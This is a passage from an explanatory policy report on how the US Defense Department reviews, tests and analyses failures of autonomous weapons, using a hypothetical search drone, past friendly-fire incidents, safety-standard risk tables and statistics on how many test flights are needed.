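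Meier's proposal suits changes to munitions much better than changes to what a drone attacks by itself. The field lawyer can see that a drone now carries a different grenade, but can't see that a retrained classifier has become worse at recognizing ambulances. Without test results, the lawyer would be approving the weapon based only on a description of it.

Wood and Hamilton propose bringing lawyers in earlier. The armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, where engineers could consult them at the company's discretion. The company would then find problems before it had built several more versions on a faulty one. This seems useful, particularly for a small firm that has never dealt with the law of war. But an adviser who spends two years helping to design a weapon may become attached to it, so a different lawyer should sign the final review. The companies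 that most need advice would also benefit least, because they could choose not to ask for it.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Only four officials may request a waiver: the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A general who urgently wants search drones has to persuade one of them to make the request.

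The directive covers the waiver procedure in one sentence. It does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require a review once the emergency has passed. Under this wording, a drone deployed under a waiver in the first week of a war could still be in use years later without any senior review.

A waiver covers only the section on senior reviews and the paragraph that requires them. The duties to test the weapon, conduct a legal review and design it for appropriate human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and still apply. In the senior review, high officials verify that others have carried out those duties. With a waiver, the Army would still have to test its search drone against jamming, but the three officials would not have to see the results before soldiers used it.

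Some exception like this is probably necessary. If an enemy began destroying American bases with a new kind of weapon, and the only available defense was not exempt from review, waiting for two full reviews could lead to more deaths than using an imperfect defense. A better waiver would expire after a few months unless the officials completed the review.

Congress has responded by asking to know more. The Congressional Research Service describes three requirements, each from a different annual defense act:

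| Defense act | Section | What the department must tell Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 251 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1066 | A comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1061 | Any waiver of the directive |

These duties let legislators ask questions but not veto a weapon. Under the first two sections, the information goes to the congressional defense committees, and the public may never see it. If the department has already revised the directive as the president ordered, the committees should know, even though no new text has appeared.

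The Senate committee's draft of the next defense bill would have gone further by writing the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also have set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could be more useful than another notice, because officials reviewing a new drone could look up what had gone wrong with similar ones.

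### What is public about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The services may not have proposed any weapons subject to the review, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted.

After the 2023 revision, the department became less forthcoming. Its spokesperson told reporters it could not comment on any particular weapon's review. In August 2023, however, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI said, "We have started that process", adding that the details were not unclassified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The department gave no explicit reason for its silence. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had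 developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

This record gives critics good reason to doubt how much the review restrains anyone. The officials who decide work for the department that wants the weapons, they apply an undefined standard, and one official can waive the whole review. The public record also doesn't show how often they approve or refuse a weapon.

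The department's defenders reply that the procedure was never meant to be an obstacle. Horowitz said in 2023 that the revision was meant to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the policy the same way. He told DefenseScoop that the working group was "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their weapon needed a review. On this view, a clear procedure helps program managers who might otherwise abandon a permissible weapon, and the officials who decide on approval are as demanding as before.

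The reply is convincing as an account of the 2023 text, which kept the requirement for senior approval at two stages and spelled out what the officials must verify. Colonel Pelini's mistake about exempt defenses shows why such clarity is useful. But the reply covers only the written rules. The critics also object to how officials apply them, and the department has published almost nothing about that.

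Some secrecy is justified. If an enemy learned that officials had approved the search drone for four tank models in open country, it would know which vehicles to disguise and where to park them. Publishing yearly counts of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal very little to an enemy and would help show whether the review has any effect.

### Faster buying and weaker review

Since 2023 the Pentagon has launched a series of efforts to get drones to its forces sooner. It can speed up buying without changing any safety or legal requirement, for example by placing larger orders, paying for factories or stopping two offices from doing the same paperwork. Faster buying weakens review only if it removes a check, or leaves reviewers with less evidence or too little time to use it.

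The first large effort was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. The Associated Press suggested that it could speed up decisions about lethal autonomy in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). Hicks, who had signed the revised directive that January, said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. A rush of new drones would give the senior officials more to review, but no public evidence shows that they lowered their standards. A second phase, Replicator 2, dealt with defenses against drones. It later became Domestic Shield, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026), an announcement by Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which now runs it.

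In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed some checks on small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum to senior leaders, exempted the two smallest classes of drone, with few exceptions, from requirements for airworthiness and material release. Material release is the process of confirming that equipment is safe and ready to issue to troops. Hegseth also ordered the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to exclude these drones from the joint minimum training standards.

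The published order to drop airworthiness and release requirements is easy to defend for unarmed quadcopters that weigh a few pounds, since a crash is unlikely to kill anyone and soldiers need thousands of them. Dropping those requirements is more serious for a small armed drone that selects its own targets. Such a drone would still need the senior review, legal review and training that the directive requires, because the order does not lift those requirements. But the officials conducting the senior review could no longer count on another office having checked the aircraft first.

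The counter-drone guidance that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, and the department released on October 2 is more mixed. The department's announcement, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), describes several changes. Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change has created a new risk. Officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. If they have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

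Most of these changes speed up administration. A second safety review of an identical jammer for the same purpose would find little that the first had missed. The 10-day limit for lawyers is less strict than it sounds, because the 10 days start only when they have the information they need. A lawyer who has not received an automated gun's error rates can presumably reply that the 10 days have not begun. According to the announcement, the guidance does not change existing policy on the operational use of these weapons or authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

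The incentives may matter more than the deadlines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the guidance requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. They must also justify every denial in writing to the counter-drone task force. A corrected version of the guidance, dated November 5, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", but does not require them to record a matching risk when they approve a weapon. This could push officials toward approving doubtful cases, although there is no public evidence that anyone has approved an unsafe weapon because of it.

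The corrected version also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with the help of a particular deputy general counsel, and it now sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, asked the Pentagon what had prompted the change and received no immediate answer. The reviews still end up with the department's general counsel, so the change seems to correct the reporting lines while keeping legal review in place.

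The guidance has little effect on the senior review. Many defenses against drones are already exempt from that review, either because an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment, or because they only jam drones. The guidance would not help the search drone, because it attacks vehicles on the ground.

Two reorganizations could affect it more. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for the department's offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The manager can direct staff in other parts of the department to coordinate the work, and so can speed up the drone's development. But that authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, so the manager cannot send the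 drone on a mission.

The other is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It is meant to deal with a purchasing system that has fallen behind the pace of technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). An internal memo of November 30 sets a deadline of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander and a date of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. The memo describes the mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports nothing in the memo about reviews.

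The planners want Congress to give the command its own powers to buy equipment, much like those of a military service. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The 2023 directive makes the heads of the military departments, the Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for senior review. It does not list the new command, which did not exist when it was written. The command would still need senior approval for an autonomous weapon, since the directive applies to the whole department, but the directive would not make its commander responsible for requesting that approval. Adding a line to the revised directive would fix this.

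In his June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon organization, had staff dedicated to analyzing civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded weapons. A fast review needs enough of these staff, because too few could keep pace only by reading less of each file.

Budget cuts may be the most direct threat to the quality of the reviews. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting funding for its office of operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That office has a seat on the working group and oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. If the cut is made, the three officials could apply the same seven checks to the search drone but have less independent evidence about whether it can tell a tank from a harvester.

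## Finding the ways a weapon can fail

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon must verify that its designers have minimized failures, so engineers need a systematic way to look for them. The Department of Defense directive defines failure as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys, infiltration of the supply chain and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

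The breadth matters for weapons that rely on trained classifiers. If the search drone mistakes a school bus for an armored vehicle, a mechanic or programmer may find nothing wrong with it. The camera works, the code runs as written, and the classifier gives the score its training leads to. The mistake is still a failure because nobody intended the drone to attack buses.

Most safeguards involve a trade-off because the weapon must still be able to attack. For example, if the drone requires a higher score before treating an object as an armored vehicle, it attacks fewer buses but lets more tanks escape.

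### Three methods of analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a weapon's components or functions. Engineers list them, ask how each could fail, and record how the failure would affect the whole weapon, how serious it would be and whether anyone would notice. The US military published a procedure for this in 1949. For the search drone, engineers might record that dust on the lens would blur the picture and make the classifier's scores unreliable, and that the operator would notice only if the video link was working. The method is thorough about single faults but weaker on combinations, because engineers usually consider one fault at a time. It can also miss accidents in which every part worked.

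Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile. Analysts put an unwanted event, such as an accident, at the top of the tree and work down through its causes, joining them with "and" if the event requires all of them and "or" if any one is enough. They can then find the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the event. If they also know how likely each cause is, they can estimate how likely the event is.

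Suppose a school bus enters a drone's search area on 1 mission in 10, the classifier mistakes it for an armored vehicle 1 time in 20, and the supervising operator fails to stop the attack 1 time in 10. If these events are independent, the drone attacks a bus on 1 mission in 2,000. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the operator can't stop the attack, and the rate rises to 1 in 200.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. For example, dust that causes classifier errors also obscures the operator's video. If the classifier errs 1 time in 4 in a dust storm and the operator misses half of those errors, the drone attacks a bus on 1 mission in 80. An analyst using only the fair-weather figures would underestimate the risk on the dustiest days by a factor of 25.

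System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when nothing breaks. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people. They then examine every command in the diagram. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, given when it does harm, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out why a person or computer might give a dangerous command or fail to give a necessary one.

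For the search drone, one such command is the recall. An operator might not send it because the screen still shows the drone waiting for approval after a colleague has switched it to attack by itself. The resulting design requirement is that the screen must always show the drone's actual mode. But the method doesn't produce probabilities, so it gives a manager with 200 such scenarios little help in deciding which to fix first. Its results also depend on what the analysts put in the diagram.

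The methods complement each other, but none will reliably uncover a cause of failure that nobody on the team can imagine. An engineer who has never been near a battlefield may not think of soldiers surrendering beside a tank, so the team should include people with battlefield experience.

### Military Standard 882E

The directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard sets out how to identify hazards, rate them, reduce them and get someone to accept the remaining risk. It requires a systematic analysis but does not require any of the three methods by default. Its more detailed analysis tasks apply only if the contract specifies them, so a carelessly written contract can leave a program with only the minimum analysis.

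The department has amended the standard but does not appear to have replaced it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a September 2023 change that added a definition of civilian harm and named its mitigation as an example of a requirement that programs should identify. The plan behind the change had called for features such as a way to abort an attack after launch, but the new wording that Hales lists is more general and mentions no such feature. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and they described a possible successor, 882F. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalog entry, lists the amended version as current, and there was no sign of a published 882F by early December 2026.

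Engineers following the standard rate each possible accident by severity and probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could permanently disable someone in part, put at least three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. The marginal and negligible categories cover smaller injuries and losses. The two ratings together give a risk level:

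| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An attack on a school bus is catastrophic, so the risk is medium even if the attack is improbable, which generally means less likely than one in a million. The program can get the risk below medium only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard specifies that doctrine, training and warnings do not count as eliminating it. An order to fly only over deserts could make an attack on a bus less likely, but the program could not record the hazard as eliminated.

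The highest category is crude, because one death, forty deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft all count as catastrophic. A program that wanted to distinguish a drone that might kill one driver from one that might kill a busload of children would need approval for a modified scale.

The probability of an accident also depends on whether one counts a single drone or all of them. Suppose an accident happens on 1 mission in 10,000. A drone that flies ten missions will probably never have an accident, but an army with 1,000 such drones should expect about one. The standard therefore describes each probability level both for an individual item and for a fleet. A "remote" accident is unlikely in the life of one item but can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet.

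Before the program exposes anyone to a known risk, an official with the right authority must accept that risk. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the weapon's users must also agree. The people in the search area have no such representative, although they may face most of the danger.

The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
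2. Change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add features or devices that interrupt the accident.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

If an accident could be catastrophic or critical, programs should avoid relying on the last group alone. This is awkward for the Pentagon's approach to autonomous weapons, which allows a commander to exercise all the human judgment before launch. To a safety engineer, the commander's choice of valley and hour, however careful, is a procedure. The drone should also have a stronger safeguard, such as a control that prevents it from firing outside the boundary the commander drew.

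### More rigor for software that acts alone

The standard treats software differently because software failures are hard to predict. Engineers can estimate how often a motor will fail from records of similar motors, but a program is usually specific to one weapon and has no comparable history. The standard therefore combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The search drone could fall into any of the top three categories, depending on how people use it and what other safeguards it has.

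| Software category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely in time | The search drone attacks with nobody supervising and no independent safeguard |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a warning that demands immediate action | An operator watches the drone and has time to stop it |
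| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete a command, and has several independent safeguards | The drone waits for approval and has other independent checks |
| Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to avoid an accident | A planning program suggests places to search |
| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | A program counts spare propellers |

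These names do not match those in the directive. For example, a supervised search drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its software may be semi-autonomous under the safety standard.

If an accident could be catastrophic, software in either of the top two categories needs the most rigorous treatment. The program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. So adding a supervisor to the search drone does not reduce the work. If the drone instead waits for approval and has enough independent safeguards to qualify for the third category, the program may skip the code analysis.

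Reading the code is less useful for a classifier, because its behavior depends mostly on its training. The program needs to examine the training pictures and the classifier's mistakes as closely as the code.

The standard also lets a program omit the required work. The program manager must then record the software's contribution to risk as high and decide whether to pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk, which at least identifies who made the decision. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard gives little detail on specific strategies for reducing risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

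### Five ways the search drone could fail

A short analysis of the search drone might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It classifies a school bus as an armored vehicle | Dust, poor light or too few buses in the training pictures | It attacks children | It requires a high score from several angles, and the commander avoids roads that buses use | Some buses look like armored vehicles from every angle, and some drivers take unusual routes |
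| It drifts outside the search area | The enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals | It attacks vehicles in a place the commander never considered | It compares its satellite position with its motion sensors and the ground below, and stops attacking if they disagree | A slow enough shift may not trigger the check |
| It loses its link | Hills or jamming | Nobody can call off an attack | It holds fire and flies home, unless the department has approved it to continue alone and the commander has ordered that | The enemy can defeat the mission by jamming, or the drone continues and nobody can stop it |
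| Troops surrender beside a vehicle | The classifier recognizes vehicles, not surrender | It kills people whom the law protects | It holds fire if it sees people standing beside the vehicle, and asks the operator | Smoke or trees may hide them, and the enemy may learn to stand people beside its tanks |
| Two drones react to each other | Each treats the other's report as independent evidence | Both become confident about a doubtful target and attack it | Each report carries its original source, and a drone counts each source once | Another unit's drones may handle reports differently |

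The last case can happen even if each drone works correctly by itself. One drone detects a tractor and reports a possible tank. The other also gives the tractor a low score as a tank, but it counts the first drone's report as evidence and sends back a higher score. The first drone then raises its own score. After a few exchanges both scores are high enough for an attack, although neither drone has detected anything new. An analysis of one drone's parts would probably miss this loop, but a diagram of how information passes between the drones should reveal it. The directive requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which includes interactions like this one.

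The classifier in the surrender case finds armored vehicles, as engineers specified, but the specification didn't cover surrender. Holding fire whenever people stand beside a vehicle would protect some who are surrendering, but it would also spare crews refueling for an attack, who are lawful targets. An operator, if available, can look for raised hands or a white flag. If the drone is alone, the designers have to choose between forgoing some lawful attacks and sometimes killing people who have surrendered. Because the drone has no pilot to protect, forgoing the attack will often be the better choice, though less so if friendly troops are waiting for help.

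Losing the link also makes several of the other failures worse, because the operator helps guard against them. The program should therefore analyze the drone separately with and without a link, rather than just list jamming as another failure in the table.

### Accidents with and without autonomy

Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On March 23, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew thought the missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery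 also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew knew less about the air traffic around it.

The Patriot system that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2 did fire autonomously, at least according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive. He writes that the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, without realizing that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired by itself. Its interceptors hit the jet and killed the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 had fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft.

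In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on its review of the Patriot's performance. It called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that training exercises had already shown that the system had trouble identifying friendly aircraft. The Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, so turning off its automatic functions would have left troops exposed to those missiles.

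The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake on July 3, 1988. During a fight with Iranian gunboats, the captain ordered them to fire at an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system worked properly and recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. An operator had also linked the airliner to an identification signal from a military aircraft, probably one on the ground at the airport. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first noticed the airliner as a possible threat.

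The investigators blamed stress and the unconscious distortion of data, and recommended changes that included showing altitude on the ship's large displays. The Navy later funded research into how crews make decisions under stress. Although no machine selected the airliner, the displays made it too easy for a frightened crew to misread the computer's data. That would count as a failure under the directive's present definition.

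In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure caused by a small broken pin. Early news reports had blamed the gun's computer, and the accident became a popular example of a robot weapon out of control. The gun could work automatically with a radar, but there is no good evidence that its software targeted the soldiers. The remedy for such an accident is a stronger part, better inspection and a physical stop that prevents the gun from turning toward neighboring guns.

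On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier's escorts with drones and missiles. Both people in the first jet ejected before the ship's missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account of the Navy's investigation.

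The equipment had given the crew a poor picture. The system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also degraded. Shortly before the firing, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, while a radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

Crew members also failed to follow procedures, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators held the captain responsible and concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. The Navy replaced him about a month after the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) points to "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment" behind the error.

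The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists weak joint training, a lack of cohesion and sailors' failure to challenge one another forcefully, but omits the faulty identification system. The Navy introduced 15 training initiatives and also spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis, so someone who read only the summary could miss that the equipment needed fixing too.

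The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire that night, so the ship was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But a weapon choosing its own targets would have depended on the same faulty identification system. The incident suggests that Senator Gallego's office was right to ask, in its June letter, how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by an AI program's targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons.

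The evidence on autonomy in the two 2026 cases is thinner. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es early in the war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the shootdown to AI and considers whether a Patriot battery may have been responsible. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. If they are right, a human pilot probably fired. CENTCOM had not confirmed either version in these accounts, so counting the case as a failure of autonomy would be a mistake.

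A US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, according to a preliminary finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the investigation was still under way and that the Pentagon would now call such cases "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. The early accounts don't indicate that the other aircraft selected its target autonomously.

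### One mistake across a whole fleet

A central worry in Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is that identical weapons share the same flaws. If 1,000 drones run the same classifier and encounter the same unfamiliar kind of bus, they may all attack. The damage depends on how much the weapons can destroy before someone notices and stops them.

The average number of mistakes can hide this danger. Suppose 1,000 gunners each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle on a given day, independently of one another. Together they will average one mistake a day, and a day with ten would be extremely rare. Now suppose 1,000 drones share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes every drone attack the wrong vehicle that day. The drones also average one mistake a day, but all 1,000 mistakes happen on the same day. A government might survive about one mistake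 a day, politically and militarily, but not 1,000 at once.

Real fleets would fall between these extremes, since drones see different vehicles from different angles in different weather. An enemy could push them toward the worst case by finding a pattern of paint or heat that fools one captured drone and then using it everywhere.

The best reply to Scharre is that people constantly make mistakes too, and theirs are harder to correct across an army. Once engineers understand a classifier's mistake, they can fix it in every drone, while a new gunner may repeat an error that experienced gunners have learned to avoid. The accidents above show that having a person decide does not always prevent mistakes, but they don't establish that people err more often than autonomous weapons, because people made the great majority of firing decisions and nobody has comparable counts of the shots that went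 right.

Human errors can also be less independent than the argument implies. Crews share training, orders and intelligence, so a bad assumption at headquarters can mislead all of them. In the Patriot case, overly broad criteria could mislead any crew whose computer used them, though each crew could still refuse to fire.

The Gettysburg case supports both sides. After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the software problem with identifying friendly aircraft was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, a Navy officer told reporters, including one from TWZ. This is the kind of shared flaw that worries Scharre. The Navy and its contractors then worked to correct it across the fleet, as his critics would expect. But such a correction depends on someone reporting the fault and someone else taking the report seriously. The identification system had been failing intermittently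 before the accident, and information about the failures had not traveled properly up the chain of command.

A correction can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once. An army can reduce this danger by giving an update to a few drones first and comparing their decisions with those of the old version. It could also use several different classifiers, so that one trick would not fool them all, but this may help less than hoped. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Classifiers trained on the same pictures of tanks could easily make the same mistakes about buses.

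Scharre's argument is strongest for weapons that fly for a long time, in large numbers, and that nobody can recall. The search drone's 30-minute flight time is therefore a safeguard, since even a drone that has lost its link must soon stop. A commander can add to it by launching 20 drones and checking what they attacked before sending the next 200. This would slow an offensive, and a commander under pressure would be tempted to skip it, so both the orders and the launch software should limit the first wave.

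## Testing, and how much reliability it can show

Engineers can use hazard analysis to identify the risk that the search drone might mistake a school bus for a tank, but they have to test the drone to find out how often it does. A few hundred flights can support a claim that it fails no more than once in 100 flights. A claim of no more than once in a million would require millions of flights, so for rare failures the Pentagon has to rely partly on other evidence.

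The Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, no matter how the department buys it or whether the Pentagon's central test office oversees the program. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as its parent policy, the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives nonbinding advice on the engineering tests that come earlier.

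### Writing a requirement that someone can test

If the Army asks for a drone that "reliably finds enemy tanks", testers have nothing to measure. A testable version might require the drone, by day and over open country, to flag at least 90 percent of tanks of four named models and no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Programs usually set both a minimum acceptable value, called the threshold, and a better value they aim for, called the objective. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes both values as part of a program's baseline.

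The Department of Defense guidebook lists vague, incomplete and untestable requirements among the main difficulties. The directive may add to these difficulties. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For the AI, officials are supposed to derive testable requirements from the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "reliable". So the requirements for the search drone's classifier, the part most likely to pick the wrong target, start from the broadest language.

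Verification checks that the drone meets the written requirement, and validation checks that the requirement matches what the Army needs. A drone that met the requirement above could still attack an armored ambulance, because the requirement covers only tanks and civilian vehicles. That drone would pass verification, and only validation could reveal the problem.

### Pictures that the developers never get

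Testers can examine the classifier long before anyone flies the drone. Developers train it on one set of pictures, adjust its settings with another, and share a third with the testers to check the finished version. The Department of Defense manual also requires an independent set that testers keep from the developers. Developers who know the test pictures can adjust a classifier until it does well on them, even without meaning to cheat. The independent set must share no pictures with the other sets, and it should include both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

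Keeping the test pictures secret helps only if they resemble what the weapon will see in war. If both groups photograph the same captured tanks on the same range in the same summer, the classifier may pass by responding to the range's yellow grass. The manual therefore suggests measuring how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures, and how closely they match the place where forces will use the weapon, which someone has to predict.

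These procedures suit software that learns from labeled examples, like the search drone's classifier. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. This leaves testers without detailed procedures for some of the software that armed forces most want to buy.

### Testing the whole drone

Engineers conduct developmental tests while they can still change the design cheaply. They test single parts first, such as the camera and classifier, then larger assemblies, and eventually fly the drone on a closed range. In operational tests, typical soldiers use the finished drone under conditions as close to war as the testers can manage. How well those soldiers supervise the drone is a separate question from how well it works alone.

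No test program can cover every situation. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the combinations of weather, terrain, nearby people and vehicles, and enemy actions could easily number in the billions to trillions. For example, ten conditions with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations.

Careful design can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as dust or no dust, produce 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pairing of any two conditions. These tests would probably expose a drone that always fails when dust and jamming occur together, but they could easily miss one that fails only when dust, a low sun and a camouflage net occur together. They also reveal little about a classifier that fails only some of the time, because each pairing may be tested only once.

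A real drone can fly over an empty range while a computer supplies simulated tanks and missiles. This lets testers study events that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, but it doesn't test whether the drone's camera can pick out tanks in real light.

The directive also requires the weapon to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can act as the enemy by jamming the link, sending false navigation signals and putting out decoys. The manual adds attacks on the AI itself, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and evasion (deceiving the finished classifier). In 2026 the department issued a separate manual on cyber developmental testing, which covers attacks on the computers (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

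The guidebook acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real one. Testers might have a few weeks and a list of known tricks, while a real enemy can study captured drones for months. Such tests can show that a drone resists the tricks the testers tried, but not how it will do against tricks nobody has invented yet.

### How many flights without a failure

Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in a failure, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle. The chance that a single flight goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* flights in a row go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers want enough flights that a drone with a failure rate of *p* or worse would get through all of them at most 5 percent of the time:

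(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this gives 298.1, so the testers need 299 flights without a failure. If they decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need more flights.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 | 473 |
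| Fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
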